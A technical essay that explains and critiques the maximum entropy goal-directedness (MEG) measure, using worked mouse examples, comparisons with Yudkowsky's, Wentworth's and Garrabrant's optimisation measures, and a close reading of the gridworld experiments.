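Ziebart's method fits its own weights, so it doesn't by itself measure how well a known utility function explains behaviour. It can also only return weighted sums of the chosen features. Suppose a mouse values cheese and water only when it gets both. If the features are "got cheese" and "got water", no weighted sum can express this, because each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

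We could put the known utility function into the exponential formula in place of the weighted sum, which amounts to setting β to 1. Researchers often do this with nonlinear utility functions when they use the method with neural networks. MacDermott and colleagues object that this has no formal justification and that the result depends on the scale of the utility function. The mouse wants the same thing whether we write the value of getting and missing the cheese as +1 and −1 or as +2 and −2. As Gleave and Toyer note, changing the scale never changes which policy is optimal. But it does change the Boltzmann policy for a fixed β.

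When β is 1 and the utilities are +1 and −1, the formula predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese about 88% of the time. With +2 and −2, it predicts about 98%. The average log-probabilities for two mice are:

| | Utilities +1 and −1 | Utilities +2 and −2 | Random forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | −0.13 | −0.018 | −0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | −0.527 | −0.818 | −0.693 |

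Doubling the numbers changes nothing about either mouse, but it makes the perfect mouse look more goal-directed and turns the forecast for the 80% mouse from better than chance to worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues give figures of −0.13 and −0.018 for this problem. Those figures are for the perfect mouse, although they are set beside the MEG of 0.19 for the 80% mouse.

One could remove the dependence on the units of utility by fixing the level of success instead of β, for example by always predicting that the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. But this forecast assumes how skilled the mouse is. On the 55% mouse it scores −1.09, much worse than chance, even though that mouse gets the cheese slightly more often than chance. Any single level has the same fault, because it penalises a system for being less or more skilled than the observer assumed.

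MEG avoids both problems by fitting β to the behaviour. If we double the utilities, the best-fitting β for the 80% mouse halves from ln 2 to (ln 2)/2, so the policy and the score stay the same. In a Markov decision process, Ziebart's method would find the same fitted policy if the utility function were its only feature. Its output is the feature's weight, which indicates what the system seems to value. MEG uses the weight only to get the policy, then scores how well that policy predicts the behaviour.

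### What the definition guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties they think any measure of goal-directedness should have. The proofs are short, and they show how much these properties depend on the maximum entropy policy set.

**Changing the scale or zero point of the utility function doesn't change a system's score.** Let the new utility function be *aU* + *b*, where *a* is not zero. A policy with expected utility *u* under the old function has *au* + *b* under the new one, so policies have equal expected utility under the new function exactly when they do under the old one. The groups of equally successful policies therefore stay the same, and so does the most random policy in each group. This means the two functions have the same maximum entropy policy set and give every system the same score. It doesn't matter, for example, if an observer values getting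 the cheese at 101 and missing it at 99.

**MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln *n* over the decisions, where *n* is the number of available actions.** The lower limit holds because the set always includes the uniform policy, which is the most random policy of all and therefore the most random one with its own expected utility. Using it as the forecast gives a difference of 0, so the best forecast gives at least 0. If the system acts uniformly at random, the score is exactly 0, because the uniform forecast is then the true one and no other forecast can beat it. The always-left mouse also scores 0, so a score of 0 doesn't imply random behaviour.

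The upper limit holds because a log-probability is never above 0. The largest possible improvement over the uniform policy is therefore 0 − ln(1/*n*), or ln *n*, at each decision. A system reaches this limit if it follows the only optimal policy. At least one optimal policy is always deterministic, so if there is only one, it must be deterministic. No other policy does as well, so it is the most random policy at its level of competence and belongs to the set. Used to predict the system's behaviour, it assigns probability 1 to every action the system takes. The same argument applies to a system that follows the only worst policy.

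A system that always chooses optimally scores lower when other choices are equally good. Suppose a mouse chooses among three tunnels and just one contains cheese. If it always picks that one, it scores ln 3, about 1.10. If two tunnels contain equally good cheese, the maximum-entropy policy for the highest utility chooses each of them half the time. A mouse that always enters the same one of the two still gets the best possible result every time, but it scores only ln 3 − ln 2, about 0.41.

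The upper limit also grows with the size of the problem. It is 0.69 for the mouse's single move, but 27.7 for a system that makes twenty moves with four options each. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and there are more opportunities to see such evidence in a larger problem. A score of 2 is impossible in the mouse's grid but low in the larger problem, so raw scores from environments of different sizes aren't comparable as degrees of goal-directedness.

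**A system has no goal-directedness towards a utility function that it cannot affect.** In the causal influence diagram, no path of arrows then leads from the system's decisions to the utility. Every policy has the same expected utility, so att(*U*) contains a single number. The most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one, so it is the only member of the set of maximum-entropy policies. The forecast is therefore the same as the baseline, and their difference is 0.

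A system's MEG is 0 if its behaviour doesn't influence the outcome, however strongly the two are correlated. For example, a cockerel crows every morning at dawn, but crowing has no effect on the sun, so the cockerel's MEG is 0 for a utility function that gives 1 if the sun rises and 0 if it doesn't.

The same reasoning solves the problem of the reward function that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) treats this old result as a sign of a wider difficulty, that an observer can explain every system with inputs and outputs as pursuing something. Under MEG, a constant utility function gives every system a score of 0, because it predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance.

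### The mouse that avoids the cheese

A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19. Its best-fitting β is −ln 2, so each extra unit of utility halves the odds of an action instead of doubling them. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as the one that always gets it. The scores match because the invariance to scale holds for negative values of *a* as well as positive ones. Multiplying the utility function by −1 turns "wants the cheese" into "wants to avoid the cheese", and every mouse has the same MEG for both.

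MacDermott and colleagues accept this result and say it fits the idea of measuring how likely a policy's performance on a utility function is to be an accident. Very bad performance can be as hard to reach by accident as very good performance. A student who gets every answer wrong in a long true-or-false test almost certainly knows the material, because someone guessing would get about half right. Similarly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time must be responding to where the cheese is.

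They acknowledge that one might prefer to call such a mouse negatively goal-directed, and they describe a signed variant that multiplies MEG by +1 if the system's expected utility is higher than the uniform policy's and by −1 if it is lower. The 20% mouse then gets −0.19 and the mouse that always avoids the cheese gets −0.69. They use the unsigned version for simplicity. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* instead uses its own measure, which is negative for performance below chance, and calls this "anti-goal-directedness".

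The signed variant gives up some of the invariance, since multiplying the utility function by −1 now reverses the sign of the score. Little is lost, because invariance is usually meant to remove the effect of arbitrary choices of units and zero point, and the direction of preference isn't arbitrary. The signed version is better for someone who wants to know whether a mouse is pursuing the cheese, because the unsigned version gives the same score to a mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that flees from it. An observer can also keep the unsigned score and report the best-fitting β next to it, since the sign of β also shows the direction.

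## What the score amounts to: how rare the performance would be by chance

The mouse that is 80% accurate on both sides and the mouse that is perfect on the left but 60% accurate on the right have the same MEG because they have the same expected utility. In a Markov decision process, a system's MEG for a known utility function depends only on the expected utility it obtains. MacDermott and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their results in a few steps.

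### Why only expected utility matters

To measure a system's MEG, we try forecasts with different values of β and find the one that improves most on the uniform forecast. We can plot each forecast's improvement against β as a curve, with β on the horizontal axis.

1. When β is 0, the forecast is the uniform policy, so the improvement is 0.
2. At any other β, the slope of the curve is E_π[*U*] − E_β[*U*], as MacDermott and colleagues show. The first term is the system's expected utility, and the second is the expected utility of the forecasting policy.
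3. The second term is the same whatever system we are testing. Two systems with the same expected utility therefore have curves that start at the same point and have the same slope everywhere, which makes them the same curve with the same peak.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is where the forecasting policy does exactly as well as the system. (If the system is optimal, the curve keeps rising towards its limit as β goes to infinity.) The fitted policy and the system then have the same expected utility, so they also have the same MEG. The fitted policy's own MEG is easy to work out, because its best forecast is itself, and a policy that forecasts itself has an average log-probability of minus its entropy. This gives

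MEG(π, *U*) = entropy of the uniform policy − highest entropy possible at π's expected utility.

For the 80% mouse, this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats, as before. For the always-left mouse, which does no better than chance, it is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.

The slope formula holds for Markov decision processes, where the system sees the full state. This argument doesn't show whether the formula also holds for a system that sees only part of the state, such as a mouse that can only smell which direction the cheese is in.

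### The smallest departure from random play

We can also state this result using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of *P* from *Q* is the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) when *P* is the true distribution. This is how much better, on average, a forecaster who knows *P* scores than one who believes *Q*. It is zero when *P* and *Q* are the same and positive otherwise. A policy's divergence from the uniform policy is the uniform policy's entropy minus the policy's own entropy, so MEG is the smallest divergence from the uniform policy among all policies that reach the system's expected utility.

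Suppose a system chooses once among three options worth 0, 1 and 3. Choosing at random gives an average of 1.33. One system takes the worst option with probability 1/3 and the best with probability 2/3. Another takes the middle and best options with equal probability. Both average 2. The most random policy that averages 2 has a β of about 0.42. The table compares all three policies with random play.

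| Probabilities of the options worth 0, 1 and 3 | Expected utility | Divergence from random play | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 2 | 0.462 | 0.139 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.405 | 0.139 |
| 0.17, 0.25, 0.58 (most random) | 2 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The first two systems are much less random than they need to be to average 2. The difference between the third column and the fourth is the regularity in their behaviour that this utility function doesn't explain. For the always-left mouse, the divergence is 0.69 nats and the MEG is 0, so the utility function explains none of the regularity.

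### What the score adds to expected utility

Above chance, MEG rises with expected utility, at a rate equal to the best-fitting β, which is positive for any system that does better than random. Below chance, the unsigned score rises as the system does worse. So for one task and one utility function, MEG ranks the systems that beat chance in the same order as expected utility does. If two mice both beat chance, for example, the one that gets the cheese more often is the more goal-directed towards it, and we can tell this without calculating any entropies. This gives some support to the objection that scores of this kind only measure performance.

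MEG converts expected utility to a common scale, nats of evidence. Expected utility by itself is in whatever units the observer chose, and it doesn't show how well a random system would have done. The conversion isn't linear. Raising a mouse's accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 0.02 nats, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.33.

The scale lets us compare performance on different tasks. Suppose one tunnel in ten contains cheese and a mouse finds it half the time. It succeeds less often than our 80% mouse, but a random mouse would find the cheese only one time in ten. The mouse in the tunnels has a MEG of 0.51, against 0.19 for the 80% mouse. The higher score means that each of its choices gives us more evidence that it is after the cheese, not that it wants cheese more.

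We can also compare different utility functions for the same system. Two systems in the table both average 2 and have the same MEG. A second hypothesis might be that they only want to avoid the worst option, which we can express by making the options worth 0, 1 and 1. MEG then rises from 0.139 to 0.405 for the system that never takes the worst option, and falls to 0 for the one that takes it a third of the time, as a random system would. We couldn't have learned this by comparing expected utilities, because a value of 2 under one function and 1 under the other are in unrelated units. Here too, the observer has to fix both hypotheses in advance.

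### Evidence, chance and luck

MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG both as an amount of evidence and as a measure of how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. These quantities are different but related, as a small example shows.

Suppose a mouse makes 20 moves, 16 of them towards the cheese. Read as evidence, the score means that the 80% forecast makes this exact record about 47 times as probable as the random forecast does, since exp(20 × 0.193) ≈ 47.

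For the other reading, we ask how often a mouse moving at random would do at least this well. The answer is 0.0059, or about once in 170 attempts. MEG gives an upper bound on this probability:

exp(−20 × 0.193) = 0.021, or 1 in 47.

The bound follows from the first reading. Every record with 16 or more successes is at least 47 times as likely under the 80% forecast as under random movement. The probabilities of these records under the 80% forecast add up to at most 1, so random movement has at most a 1/47 chance of producing one of them.

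The bound is loose for short records and gets relatively tighter for long ones. The negative logarithm of the chance probability, divided by the number of moves, is 0.26 nats per move for 16 successes in 20. For 80 successes in 100, where the chance probability is about 6 in ten billion, it is 0.21, and it approaches 0.193 as the record gets longer at the same success rate. In this simple setting, then, MEG is the exponential rate at which the probability of performing this well by chance falls as the number of moves grows.

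The formula above can mislead when rewards depend partly on luck. Suppose a mouse can press one of two levers. Lever A delivers a pellet 60% of the time and lever B delivers one 40% of the time. Always pressing A is the only optimal policy, so a mouse that does this gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats per press. It can expect 12 pellets over 20 presses. A mouse that presses levers at random has about a 25% chance of getting at least that many, but the formula would suggest a chance of about one in a million.

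The figure of one in a million is correct for the choices, since a random mouse would press A twenty times in a row about that rarely. An observer who sees which lever the mouse presses therefore has excellent evidence that it prefers A, but one who can only count the pellets has almost none. The same problem arises when some situations are easier than others, because a random system may do well by happening to face the easy ones. In such environments, MEG measures how rare the system's choices would be by chance, judged by what they achieve on average, but the results may be quite ordinary.

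### Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation

The idea of measuring purposeful behaviour by its improbability is older than MEG. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the following measure.

1. Rank all the possible outcomes from the least preferred to the most preferred.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes, or use a probability measure if some outcomes should count for more than others.
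4. Take the logarithm to base 2 and reverse its sign, which gives an answer in bits.

Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because a random draw would do at least as well a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky shares Dennett's test for when to ascribe a goal, but in his version, knowing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should let us describe its future behaviour more briefly.

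The two measures agree in the simplest cases. If one option in eight achieves an all-or-nothing goal and a system always takes that option, Yudkowsky's measure gives 3 bits. MEG gives ln 8, or 2.08 nats, which is the same amount.

They differ when outcomes are better or worse by degrees. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) extends Yudkowsky's measure from single outcomes to actions by averaging over each action's possible outcomes. Since the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, it can't distinguish a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best from one that is barely better than the worst. Their follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures*, gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always leads to the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3, while one that leads to the best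 outcome half the time and the worst half the time has an expected utility of 2. But Yudkowsky's measure gives the first action 0.58 bits and the second 0.79. Random behaviour also scores above zero on average, because the measure is zero only when the worst outcome is certain.

If a system can choose directly among the three outcomes, signed MEG ranks the two actions in the opposite order. The first scores 0.085 nats, and the second, which does worse than chance, scores −0.019.

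Yudkowsky also mentions a version for cases where we know the utility function and the consequences of each plan. It measures how improbably high a plan's expected utility is, relative to some measure over all possible plans. This closely resembles MEG but defines chance differently. The mouse has four deterministic plans, and only one of them always gets the cheese, so choosing a whole plan at random would do this well a quarter of the time, which gives 2 bits. Under MEG, chance means making each actual move at random, and the perfect mouse gets 1 bit.

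A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure gives the probability of doing *at least* this well by chance, whereas evidence for an optimiser depends on how probable the actual result is with and without one. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do at least that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

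MEG largely avoids this problem, since it compares the probabilities that two forecasts give to the actual moves. But we choose one of those forecasts after seeing how well the mouse did. If we had instead assumed beforehand that every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the record of 16 successes in 20 would favour that hypothesis over random movement by about 10 to 1, rather than 47 to 1. Yudkowsky says in his post that we have to use some of our evidence to work out how powerful an optimiser is, and only the remainder counts in favour of there being one. MEG doesn't subtract the evidence used this way, so its ratio is higher.

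### Utility as code length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) connects utility and bits in another way. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable states and long ones to improbable states, as Morse code does with letters. Wentworth shows that for any utility function over finitely many states, we can construct a probability distribution in which better states are more probable. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average description length in an efficient code for that distribution. For example, building a house shortens the description of the world in a code designed for a world with a house in it.

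The probability of each state is proportional to 2^(αU), where U is the state's utility and α can be any positive number. The maximum-entropy policies in MEG have the same exponential form, with β in place of α, but they are distributions over actions rather than states of the world.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel explain that the number of bits an agent removes from the description doesn't work as a measure of optimisation, because it depends on the scale of the utilities. If α is 1 and the utilities of getting and missing the cheese are +1 and −1, the code needs 0.32 bits to describe the good outcome and 2.32 to describe the bad one. Getting the cheese therefore saves 2 bits, exactly the difference in utility, and doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits saved. MEG avoids this problem by fitting β to the behaviour.

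### What we could ask of a measure of optimisation

*Optimisation Measures* sets out what MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted from a measure, a year before MEG. It compares the distribution of outcomes that an action produces with a default distribution, which describes what would happen without any optimisation. They list seven requirements:

1. The measure changes continuously as the distributions and the utility function change.
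2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
4. The measure is zero when expected utility is the same as under the default.
5. Higher expected utility always gives a higher value.
6. The value for a mixture of two distributions is the corresponding average of their values.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

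They prove that the first six requirements together allow only expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and divided by some unit. The sixth requirement forces the measure to be an average of fixed numbers, one for each outcome. The fifth then requires these numbers to rank every mixture of outcomes just as the utilities do, and only a rescaled version of the utility function can do that. Expected utility that has only been shifted and rescaled hardly seems interesting, so they conclude that the seventh requirement probably conflicts with the rest. The seventh requirement is informal, so this isn't quite an impossibility theorem, and they call the result "moderately strong evidence".

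If we apply the requirements on this list to policies and use the signed variant, MEG satisfies the second, third, fourth and fifth. It fails the sixth, which is why it isn't just a rescaling of expected utility. For example, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 and a random mouse scores 0. A mouse that flips a coin to decide which of the two to imitate gets the cheese 75% of the time and scores 0.13, well below the 0.35 average of the other two scores.

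MEG also fails the first requirement, which is more worrying. The mouse in the three-tunnel example always enters the same one of the two tunnels with equally good cheese, and it scores 0.41. If the cheese in that tunnel were better by a single crumb, the mouse would be following the only optimal policy and would score 1.10. The higher score is defensible if the crumb is real, since a mouse that reliably detects so small a difference would be showing remarkable discrimination. But the difference may exist only in the observer's hypothesis, because whoever assigned utilities to the two pieces of cheese happened to make one slightly higher. I think anyone reporting a MEG score for a near-perfect system should check whether it stays about the same when the utilities change slightly.

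The post leaves open how a measure should treat a sequence of events. In information theory, the information in two independent events is the sum of the information in each, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest looking for something similar for optimisation. MEG adds up in this way when a system is equally skilled throughout, so twenty moves by the 80% mouse score twenty times as much as one, but it doesn't when skill is uneven. A mouse that is 90% accurate on one move and 55% accurate on another scores 0.37 if we score the moves separately and add the results, but only 0.21 if we score them together on total utility. A mouse that is 72.5% accurate on both moves also scores 0.21, because the joint score depends only on total expected utility and not on how skill is divided between the moves.

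### Garrabrant's proposal

The measure in these posts most similar to MEG was suggested by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, and *Optimisation Measures* presents it as a way to resolve the conflict. It is based on disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from its default, for better or worse. The amount of optimisation is the least disturbance that would achieve a result at least as good as the actual one. Any further disturbance the agent causes doesn't count as optimisation. The post uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure disturbance, though it mentions other options.

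This is close to the description of MEG as the smallest divergence from random play that reaches a given expected utility, but it differs in two ways, both of which have large effects.

The divergence isn't symmetric, and the two measures use it in opposite directions. MEG averages over the more successful policy's behaviour and measures how badly the random forecast predicts it. Garrabrant's measure, as the post defines it, averages over the default distribution and measures how badly the improved distribution predicts it. The direction hardly matters for the 80% mouse, but for the perfect mouse Garrabrant's divergence is infinite, because a distribution in which the mouse always gets the cheese gives zero probability to the misses that occur by default.

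The second difference is that Garrabrant's distributions are over outcomes, and no available action would produce some of them. MEG considers only policies that the system could follow. The example of the mouse with the two levers shows the effect.

| | MEG (nats) | Garrabrant's measure (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | ∞ |
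| Always presses the 60% lever | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Always pressing the better lever raises the chance of a pellet only from 50% to 60%, a small change in outcomes, but no mouse could choose better. Outcomes are the right measure of how much a system has changed the world, but to judge whether it is trying to get pellets, one should look at its choices, as MEG does.

### Rare is not the same as difficult

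All these measures depend on how rare a result would be by chance, which can be a poor guide to how hard it is to achieve. Toby, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the string must be all ones or all zeros. In the second, the string must be a sound file of a nice song. The first task has far fewer solutions and so takes many more bits of optimisation, but a few lines of code can produce a solution.

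Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone trying strings at random would find it the harder of the two. He thinks a measure of how impressive a solution is would have to be more complicated and should be built on top of this simpler one. His reply also applies to MEG. A program that outputs only zeros would get an enormous score for the first task, and that score would accurately reflect how unlikely a random string is to do as well.

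Two equally rare results can also take different amounts of effort. In a comment on Wentworth's post, localdeity imagined placing ten heavy rocks in a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. Filling the top row is as specific a result as filling the bottom row, but it takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy matters because we could have used it elsewhere, so a fuller description of the problem would include the energy's other possible uses.

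Wentworth was less troubled by localdeity's other example, someone who is content with three quarters of all possible states of the world. Satisfying this person narrows the possibilities by less than half a bit, however much they care about the outcome. Wentworth considered this an advantage, because such a broad goal is easy to achieve. MEG also gives low scores for easy goals. If three options in four satisfy a goal, a system that always satisfies it and chooses evenly among the three scores only ln(4/3), or about 0.29 nats.

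Rarity also depends on what we mean by chance. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is more or less the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in the desert, and a default that reflects this must already contain most of what we wanted to learn from the measure. Another commenter objected that an agent would seem to optimise less as we came to understand how it works, because its success would surprise us less. Someone pointed out in reply that the relevant surprise is what we would feel if we assumed there was no optimiser, and learning about the agent doesn't change that.

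MEG always uses the uniform policy as its baseline. Nobody has to estimate how likely tacos are in the desert, and the baseline stays the same however much we know about the system. But it depends on how we list the available actions, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that coarser or finer descriptions of a decision may change the score. Suppose we record the 80% mouse's moves as one of eight compass directions instead of as left or right, and only one direction leads to the cheese. If the mouse still succeeds 80% of the time and its mistakes are spread over the other seven directions, its MEG rises from 0.19 to 1.19 nats, because a random mouse would now succeed only one time in eight instead of one time in two.

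## Computing the score, and the gridworld experiments

Computing MEG for a single move takes a simple formula and a search for the best β. MEG is harder to compute for a system that makes many moves, because each move affects which situations arise later. In a Markov decision process, MacDermott and colleagues build the maximum-entropy policies with soft value iteration, an algorithm from Ziebart, and then search for the β whose policy best predicts the system.

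### Working backwards from the last step

Ordinary value iteration finds an optimal policy by starting at the last step, where the best action is easy to identify, and working back. It values each state by the best action available there. Soft value iteration instead uses a smoothed maximum that gives every action some weight.

1. At the last step, let *Q*(*s*, *d*) be the expected utility of taking action *d* in state *s*.
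2. Compute the soft value of each state, *V*(*s*) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *d*)), where the sum runs over the actions.
3. Go back one step. *Q*(*s*, *d*) is now the expected utility at this step plus the expected soft value of the next state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first step.
5. In each state, choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β *Q*(*s*, *d*)).

The soft value of a state is the expected utility the policy will collect from then on, plus the policy's remaining entropy divided by β. For positive β, a state therefore has a higher soft value if it leaves the system free to act randomly later. Gleave and Toyer describe the modelled agent as maximising its return plus a bonus for randomising.

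Suppose a mouse in a corridor starts two squares to the left of some cheese and makes two moves, each one square left or right. Its utility is 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. Let β be ln 3, about 1.10, so that one unit of utility triples the odds.

If the first move took the mouse right, going right again is worth 1 and going left is worth 0. The odds are 3 to 1, so the mouse goes right 75% of the time. If the first move took the mouse left, the cheese is out of reach and the mouse moves at random. The soft values of these two positions are (ln 4)/β = 1.26 and (ln 2)/β = 0.63. The odds of going right on the first move are therefore 4 to 2, a probability of 67%. Under this policy, the mouse gets the cheese half the time, since 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5.

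The policy is more likely to choose the right move on the second step than on the first, because a wrong second move loses the mouse a cheese that was within reach, while a wrong first move loses it only a 75% chance of one.

### Searching for β

Suppose we want to score a mouse that has a 71% chance of going right on each move, and so gets the cheese half the time. The slope of the score with respect to β is the mouse's expected utility minus the forecasting policy's. The algorithm runs soft value iteration for the current β, computes this difference, multiplies it by a step size and adds the result to β.

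At β = 0, the forecasting policy is uniform and gets the cheese 25% of the time. The mouse gets it 50% of the time, so the difference is 0.25, and a step size of 4 takes β to 1. The new policy gets the cheese 47.5% of the time, so the next step is much smaller and takes β to 1.0985. The exact value of β is ln 3, or about 1.0986. The mouse's MEG is 0.14 nats, out of a possible 1.39 for two moves.

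This search can't get stuck on a lower peak, because the score has only one peak. The forecasting policy for a given β maximises β times expected utility plus entropy, so raising β never lowers the policy's expected utility. The score's slope is the mouse's expected utility, which is fixed, minus the forecasting policy's. The slope therefore never increases as β rises, so once the score starts to fall, it can't climb again.

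If the mouse always gets the cheese, no finite β gives the maximum score. At every finite β, the forecasting policy does slightly worse than the mouse, so the slope stays positive and β keeps growing. The score still approaches a finite limit, which is 1.3863 here. It is 1.366 at β = 5 and 1.3862 at β = 10, but progress slows because the slope shrinks near the limit. Any actual run must stop before reaching the limit, so it underestimates an optimal system's score at least slightly.

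In their proof, MacDermott and colleagues say the policies at the two extremes choose uniformly among the best actions or among the worst. This is true for one move but not always for several. Three of the four routes in the corridor miss the cheese, and the most random way to miss it is to take each of them a third of the time. Two of the three begin with a move to the left, so the mouse first moves left with probability 2/3 rather than 1/2, even though it can still be certain of missing the cheese after either first move. Soft value iteration gives the correct 2/3 as β falls towards minus infinity, so the error doesn't affect the algorithm.

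### What the computation needs

Recordings can stand in for the system's policy but not for the environment, because the slope contains the expected utility of the forecasting policy, which visits states that the system may never reach. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require the ability to run different policies in the environment and measure the results. They don't require an explicit causal model, but they say that nobody can compute MEG from observational data alone.

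They adapted their program from imitation, an open-source library of methods for learning from demonstrations. Its version of soft value iteration needs a complete table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, not just the ability to run policies. At each time step, it averages over every possible next state for each state and action. With 40 states and four actions, that takes 6,400 multiplications. The Taxi problem, with 500 states and six actions, would take 1.5 million, which is still easy for a computer. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. A system described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states, and no computer could store the table, let alone go through it again for each new value of β.

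MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the computation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings, and they ran their experiments on a laptop. They suggest estimating the soft values from samples instead of computing them exactly. Gleave and Toyer describe related methods that have worked on simulated robots with continuous movements, so this may work for MEG too. But an approximate policy adds a source of error, because it may lie outside the maximum entropy policy set, and a policy outside the set can predict a system better or worse than the best policy inside it.

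### When the utility function is unknown

The experiments also include a score for an observer who doesn't know the utility function. This observer picks a class of candidate functions, and the system's score is its highest MEG for any function in the class. For example, suppose we think the mouse in the small grid cares only about whether it gets the cheese. Scale and zero point make no difference, so the only candidates are that it prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or is indifferent. The first two give the same unsigned score and the third gives 0, so the unknown-utility score equals the ordinary MEG for cheese.

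For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which takes a state and outputs its utility. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights and β together, in whatever direction improves the prediction. (The formula they give for the weights leaves out a factor of β. This affects only the size of the steps when β is positive, but reverses their direction when it is negative.)

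A single peak is no longer guaranteed, because predictive accuracy can have many peaks as a function of the network's weights. The algorithm may stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

A good fit also doesn't identify the utility function. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial from the same library, imitation, trains a network of the same size to explain an expert's behaviour in a version of the gridworld that MacDermott and colleagues use. The resulting policy earned an average of 324.8 per run, against the expert's 325.1, but the learned reward function was quite different from the true one. It rated the squares below the top row almost as highly as the top row, because the wind in this world would soon blow the agent up there.

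### Adding noise in CliffWorld

CliffWorld is a gridworld with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, and the squares between them along the top row are a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gets +10 whenever it is in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else, so it does best by going around the cliff quickly and then staying at the goal.

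In the first experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored ε-greedy policies, which act at random a fraction ε of the time. The unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs, because they depend on the network's random starting weights.

| ε | MEG for the environment's reward | Unknown-utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
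| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall as the policy gets noisier, as MacDermott and colleagues expected. They explain that a nearly uniform policy doesn't look goal-directed towards any utility function over states.

The first column starts surprisingly low. In the second experiment, a fully optimal policy for the same reward scores 37.8, so making 10% of its moves random would remove 94% of its score. The paper doesn't comment on this. Some drop is natural, since MEG is steepest near the optimum, but the mouse in the small grid loses only about half its score when it makes a mistake on one move in ten.

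To judge whether noise could explain the rest, we need to know how many steps a run lasts, which the paper doesn't state. The library's examples differ, with 40 steps in the tutorial and 8 in imitation's *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)*. If the agent can move in four directions, each step adds at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 steps. A 40-step run would fit well. In the goal corner, moving up or right pushes against a wall, so two of the four actions are equally good and each step there adds only ln 2. An optimal agent that spent about 15 steps travelling and 25 in the corner would score close to 37.8.

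On those assumptions, the noisy agent should score much higher than 2.4. Once in the corner, it makes a harmful move (left or down) on only 5% of its steps. A soft-optimal policy with β around 0.2 would predict its moves there about 0.4 nats per step better than chance, or roughly 10 nats over the time it spends there. This is a rough estimate and not a replication, but it suggests that something else lowered the scores in the first column. The search for β may have stopped too early, or the two experiments may have used different settings. Until someone checks by rerunning the published code, the figures are weak evidence about how MEG treats a small amount of noise.

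The unknown-utility score is also hard to interpret at the other end of the table, where ε is 0.7. The agent still takes the best of four actions 47.5% of the time, and over 40 steps its policy would differ from the uniform one by 4.7 nats, but the algorithm found a utility function that accounts for only 0.10 nats. Perhaps no utility function over states explains much more of this behaviour, or the algorithm may have stopped at a poor solution. We can't tell which from the score, because it is only a lower bound.

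The small rise in the first column from 0.001 to 0.008 at ε = 0.9 probably occurs because the score is unsigned. It isn't sampling noise, since the calculation for a known utility function involves no randomness. If the agent does worse than random play at ε = 0.9, its score will still be positive, and the signed variant would give −0.008. This is plausible in CliffWorld because the starting corner is safe, and an agent that takes the best action only slightly more often than the others will drift away from it, along the cliff. The wind can then blow the agent onto the cliff squares long before it reaches the goal. A purely random agent drifts less and may spend more time near the safe corner. This is conjecture, but anyone with the code could test it by printing the expected utilities.

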